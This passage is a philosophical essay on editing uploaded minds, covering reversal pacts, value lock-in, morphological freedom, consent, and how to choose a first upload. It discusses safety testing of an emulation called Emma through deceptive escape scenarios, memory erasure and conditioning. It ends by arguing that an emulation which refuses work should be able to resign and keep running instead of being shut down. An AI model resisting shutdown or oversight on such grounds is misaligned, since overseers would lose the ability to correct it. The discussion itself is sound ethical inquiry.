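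Trial copies can reveal side effects, but they are people too. Bradley and Saad argue that it is wrong to create a mind merely to test it, even if that mind wants to be tested more than anything else. Unlike a company that copies someone else, an upload who copies herself for a trial has a strong reason to be careful, because she expects that she may wake up as the copy.

A rule that requires an upload to wait before an edit must specify whether the wait is measured in her time or calendar time. If she runs 1,000 times faster than a human, a year of her time passes in less than nine hours, which is too little time for her slower friends to notice that something is wrong. A calendar year would last a thousand years for her, unless she slowed down to their speed while she waited. Waiting protects her better against impulses than against pressure, since an employer who wants the edit this March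 will probably still want it next March.

Comparing a changed mind with the original sounds more reliable. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a government could keep AI systems loyal to a constitution by reloading the first version of the AI to check later ones, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. An upload might similarly consult an unedited copy of herself about her edits. Nobody could corrupt that copy gradually if it started unchanged every time.

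But she also wouldn't remember earlier consultations. If she would approve a certain edit one time in five, depending on how it was described, anyone who woke her ten times with different descriptions would have an 89% chance of getting at least one yes. She would need a record of every consultation, kept by someone with no stake in the answer. After a few centuries, she would also know very little about the edited upload's world.

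In a footnote, Bostrom outlines two versions of a safety pact that gives someone the power to reverse an upload's self-modifications. In one, the upload authorizes agents she trusts to reverse the changes if they believe she would not have approved of the result beforehand. In the other, she appoints a copy of herself, which can reverse the changes within a set period if it judges that they have been for the worse.

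These standards can conflict. Suppose a devoted city dweller edits her memory, and as a side effect comes to love the countryside and is much happier there. She might never have approved of this change beforehand, but it is not obviously for the worse. A pact should state which standard applies.

The overseer could also change, take a bribe or enjoy the power. The pact needs someone to enforce it, too. An edited upload who controls her hardware can lock the overseer out, but if the overseer controls it, he can do far worse things than reverse an edit. It would probably be safest for a third party to run the machine and reverse an edit only on grounds that the pact allows.

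### A year without grief

Suppose an upload called Ruth lost her husband two years ago and wants to remove her grief. She makes a copy, who keeps the grief and may reverse the edit within a year.

Ruth first has to say what she wants to lose. Her grief includes crying at four in the morning, but also caring that he is gone. She might write: "I want to sleep and to work. I still want to keep his letters, and to talk about him with our son." Other people could check whether most of this came true.

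Six months later Ruth is sleeping well and seeing her friends again, but she has thrown the letters away. The copy has grounds to step in under Bostrom's first standard, because Ruth had asked to keep the letters. It might decide under the second that they were an acceptable loss. Ruth says that she is fine and begs the copy not to bring the pain back.

Her plea should count for something, but it can't settle the matter, because her indifference to the letters may be an effect of the edit. She agreed to the pact with this situation in mind, and unlike a copy who has promised to let someone delete her, she would survive the reversal. The best remedy, if engineers could do it, would be to restore enough of her attachment for her to miss the letters without spoiling her sleep. Overriding her would be harder to justify in the eleventh month if she had remarried by then.

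Whether Ruth should want the pact depends on how often the copy would be wrong. Suppose the edit has a 20% chance of going badly, and the copy would reverse 70% of bad edits but also 20% of good ones.

| Outcome | Without the pact | With the pact |
|---|---|---|
| Good edit stays | 80% | 64% |
| Copy reverses a good edit | – | 16% |
| Bad edit stays | 20% | 6% |
| Copy reverses a bad edit | – | 14% |

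The pact saves Ruth from a bad edit 14% of the time and makes her lose a good one 16% of the time. It is worth having if being stuck with a bad edit is more than about 1.14 times as bad as losing a good one. Being stuck is probably that much worse, since Ruth could retry a good edit after a mistaken reversal but might never want to undo a bad one.

The bigger problem is that if the copy runs for the whole year, she will be a grieving widow with a life of her own, and nobody should delete her when the pact expires. Ruth will have rid herself of the grief but left the copy to live with it. Ruth could keep the copy paused and wake her for a day at a time, but the copy would judge every report with her grief as raw as on the day of the edit. A sister who knew Ruth well would be a better overseer, because she has her own life to go back to.

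### Drift or lock-in

Ruth's pact ends after a year because a permanent one would let a single moment of her life govern the rest of it. Societies face the same danger. MacAskill favours a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in once its long-run future is much less uncertain than before. So values can be locked in while still changing, if they can now change only within a narrow range.

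Death has so far helped to prevent lock-in, but it wouldn't end a regime of loyal copies like the one Shulman described. MacAskill gives the example of a Stalin who uploaded himself in the 1950s. A later ruler might not need police, because he could design his subjects to approve of him. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. If moral progress depends partly on children growing up with different values from their parents, well-meaning parents could end it by choosing their children's values.

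People could also use self-modification to make their beliefs and loyalties permanent. A believer might make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member might prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill expects there might be strong social pressure to make such edits. Some preferences would also be self-protecting. For example, someone who wished to obey a certain teacher, and wished to keep that wish, would have a reason not to edit it out.

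Temporary control can become permanent too, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. How long they last depends on whether each term is safer than the one before. With a 10% chance of losing power in every term, they would have a 35% chance of staying in power for ten terms, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each term, they would have an 81% chance of ruling forever.

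MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. But his personal estimate is that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Even a much smaller fall would be a reason to take care over early rules.

Leaving everything open also has dangers. If an AI gave people whatever they wanted while also changing what they wanted, a whole society's values could drift as Gandhi's do with his pills, with people endorsing every step. Making the AI more obedient to people's current wishes wouldn't help, because those wishes would themselves be drifting.

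A designer could anchor the AI to the values people hold now. That would rule out the strangest outcomes, but it would also let one generation permanently overrule descendants who might know better. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* sets a more demanding standard, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimate and illegitimate changes are hard to tell apart, especially once an edit has changed the people who have to judge.

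Drift can also lead to lock-in. If a society's values wander freely, and it has a 1% chance each century of settling on values that forbid further change, there is a 63% chance that this will happen within 10,000 years. Anyone who wants to keep the future open therefore has to make at least one rule hard to remove, a ban on irreversible edits and laws. The ban would be a small lock-in, but an acceptable one, since people could still adopt almost any other values. Most other rules could expire every 20 years unless people renewed them.

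### Leaving the choice to each mind

A more liberal policy would let every mind decide for itself. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg discusses a right to modify one's body or not, which he derives from the rights to one's own body and to liberty. His earlier *Morphological Freedom* extends this right to the brain, because preventing changes to someone's brain also prevents the mental states those changes would have made possible.

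There is also a practical argument for letting uploads try different edits. Sandberg describes Todd Huffman, who implanted a magnet in his fingertip expecting to sense other magnets, but found he was more sensitive to motors and live cables. Nobody can fully predict what a new ability will be like, so society has to learn from people who try it. Thousands of uploads trying different edits would discover more than any committee, and a single mistake would be unlikely to harm them all. Sandberg suggests that the people who experiment might owe others a record of what happened.

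The arguments for this freedom also limit it. If the right is based on autonomy, it can't cover changes that undermine autonomy. If it is based on a person's interests, it can't cover changes that defeat those interests. Sandberg thinks permanently reducing one's own intelligence would nearly always do so. And if it is based on the idea that humans change themselves by nature, the ability to change is the one thing nobody may remove. All three arguments count against making one's faith immune to evidence, so liberals and opponents of lock-in can agree about the worst edits.

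They may disagree about milder commitments. Sandberg observes that body modifications would lose much of their meaning if they were reversible. An upload might feel the same about editing herself to stay faithful to her husband. A compulsory safety pact would turn her vow into a one-year trial. The law could let her waive the pact if the edit left her able to reconsider, so the vow would be hard to break but not unbreakable.

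Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that other people must not interfere but don't have to help. That is enough for someone who wants a tattoo and can find a willing artist. But an upload on rented hardware may need the operator's permission to access her own code. Unless she also has a right of access, the operator can keep her from modifying herself by withholding that permission.

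The freedom to stay the same may need even more protection. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues for a right to "revelatory autonomy", roughly the right of people to discover for themselves who they will become by making a transformative choice. *Don't Tell Me to Change* treats this idea favourably and discusses a right not to have transformative experiences. Uploads would probably need such a right most at work, where an employer might prefer candidates who had already deleted their need for companionship.

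### Who may edit another mind?

Bradley and Saad tell a story about a mind whose goals other people edit. In 2080 a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a whole brain emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. She isn't an upload of any of them, and at first she is barely coherent. Once she can think clearly, the company tries to make sure that she is safe:

1. It places her in virtual situations that set her values against humanity's interests, sometimes after tricking her into believing that she has escaped.
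2. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.
3. It links unwelcome thoughts to fear or stress until she stops having them.
4. It makes her averse to reflecting on her own values.
5. It keeps returning her to her most productive states. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes that she has just had a nap and a nice vacation.

This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. OpenMind then begins renting her out. After that, it tests copies of her for about 10 billion more subjective years before their general release.

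Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They think developers could easily wrong an emulation in any of these ways while trying to make it safe, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind can't easily justify its treatment of Emma by saying that she agrees to it, because the process of producing her consent begins before she can give any. Consent should also be informed, but the tests depend on deceiving her. The standard for consent should be higher when a harmful procedure mainly benefits others, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. And because her mind keeps changing, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

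Some philosophers think it could be permissible to create minds that want to serve. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to plunge joyfully into the Sun for science. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could build Emma with such values from the start. The company would have to train them into her, using the methods that her consent was supposed to justify. Giving her pleasure afterwards wouldn't make up for this, since many of the copies that suffered would no longer exist.

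Doubt about whether Emma is conscious doesn't remove the problem either. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that she has interests like a human's would mean her treatment needs to be justified. The story involves 10 billion years of testing, so a 1% chance amounts to 100 million expected years in the life of someone who matters morally.

OpenMind has a serious reason for what it does, because a hostile mind that could copy itself might endanger everyone. Bradley and Saad accept that there is strong moral reason to align such minds if people create them, but they recommend delaying the creation of these minds until the ethical problems are resolved.

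An upload would have one advantage over Emma, because she would begin with a person's values and memories and could give or refuse consent before anyone edited her. A fair rule would forbid editing a competent mind unless it had consented beforehand and could still withdraw that consent. Under this rule, others could restrict a dangerous upload's actions but not rewrite her desires. Confinement is also one of Bradley and Saad's ten wrongs, and would need strong evidence to justify it. But a confined upload can still object, and a court can release her if it finds it made a mistake.

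A mind that couldn't decide for itself, perhaps because of a faulty scan, would need a guardian. The guardian could approve repairs that benefited the mind, much as doctors treat unconscious patients, but not changes that merely made it more useful.

### Choosing the first upload

A project could avoid much of this by scanning someone whose values seemed good enough to leave unchanged. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose choosing the first upload partly by values. They expect the upload to become superintelligent and compare the decision to choosing what sort of god to have.

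The criteria for choosing a volunteer use Schwartz's theory of values, which Liang and colleagues later used with coding agents. The ideal volunteer would care about the welfare of everyone and of the people close to her, and would have little interest in power. She would also value achievement, novelty and independence, which research has linked to life satisfaction. Candidates would be between 21 and 65. The project would exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence. It would also exclude its own researchers and their relatives, because they might feel pressure to volunteer.

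To select candidates, the project would advertise worldwide, then give applicants personality tests that were deliberately a little long and tedious, to discourage anyone who wasn't serious. Finally, a small group would live together with the researchers for as long as the project could afford. The researchers could see how the candidates behaved from day to day, and candidates who had second thoughts could leave.

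The last stage is the most valuable part of the plan, because tests alone could make the choice worse. Suppose 2% of 10,000 applicants are skilled manipulators, and half of those work out which answers will pass. If only 5% of the honest applicants fit the profile, 100 manipulators and 490 honest people will pass. Manipulators would then rise from 2% of applicants to 17% of those who pass. The starting proportion might be above 2%, since Laakasuo's group found that manipulative people approve more of uploading.

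Feygin and colleagues would also like the volunteer to be somewhat passive and averse to conflict. That would suit the researchers, but an upload who avoids conflict may not complain when someone mistreats her. The psychiatric exclusions are crude, since they would rule out a gentle person with bipolar disorder and let in a ruthless person who had never seen a psychiatrist.

Even an admirable person might behave differently after being copied a million times, and no test on a human could rule that out. Feygin and colleagues hope to upload several people from different cultures in the first round, and would prefer a team of AI safety researchers. Several uploads who can watch and restrain one another seem safer than one who has passed every test, as long as they don't all share the same blind spots.

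Researchers could read the volunteer's memories of her husband and friends, so Feygin and colleagues suggest that people close to her should also give informed consent.

The volunteer and the researchers must settle before the scan what happens if the emulation stops believing in the project and refuses to work. The researchers might want to shut it down, or to hold it to a contract that the volunteer signed. If the question is left until after the scan, the emulation will be negotiating with the people who control its hardware. The contract should let it resign and go on running. The volunteer should insist on that clause while she can still withdraw, because someone with her memories will be bound by whatever she signs.
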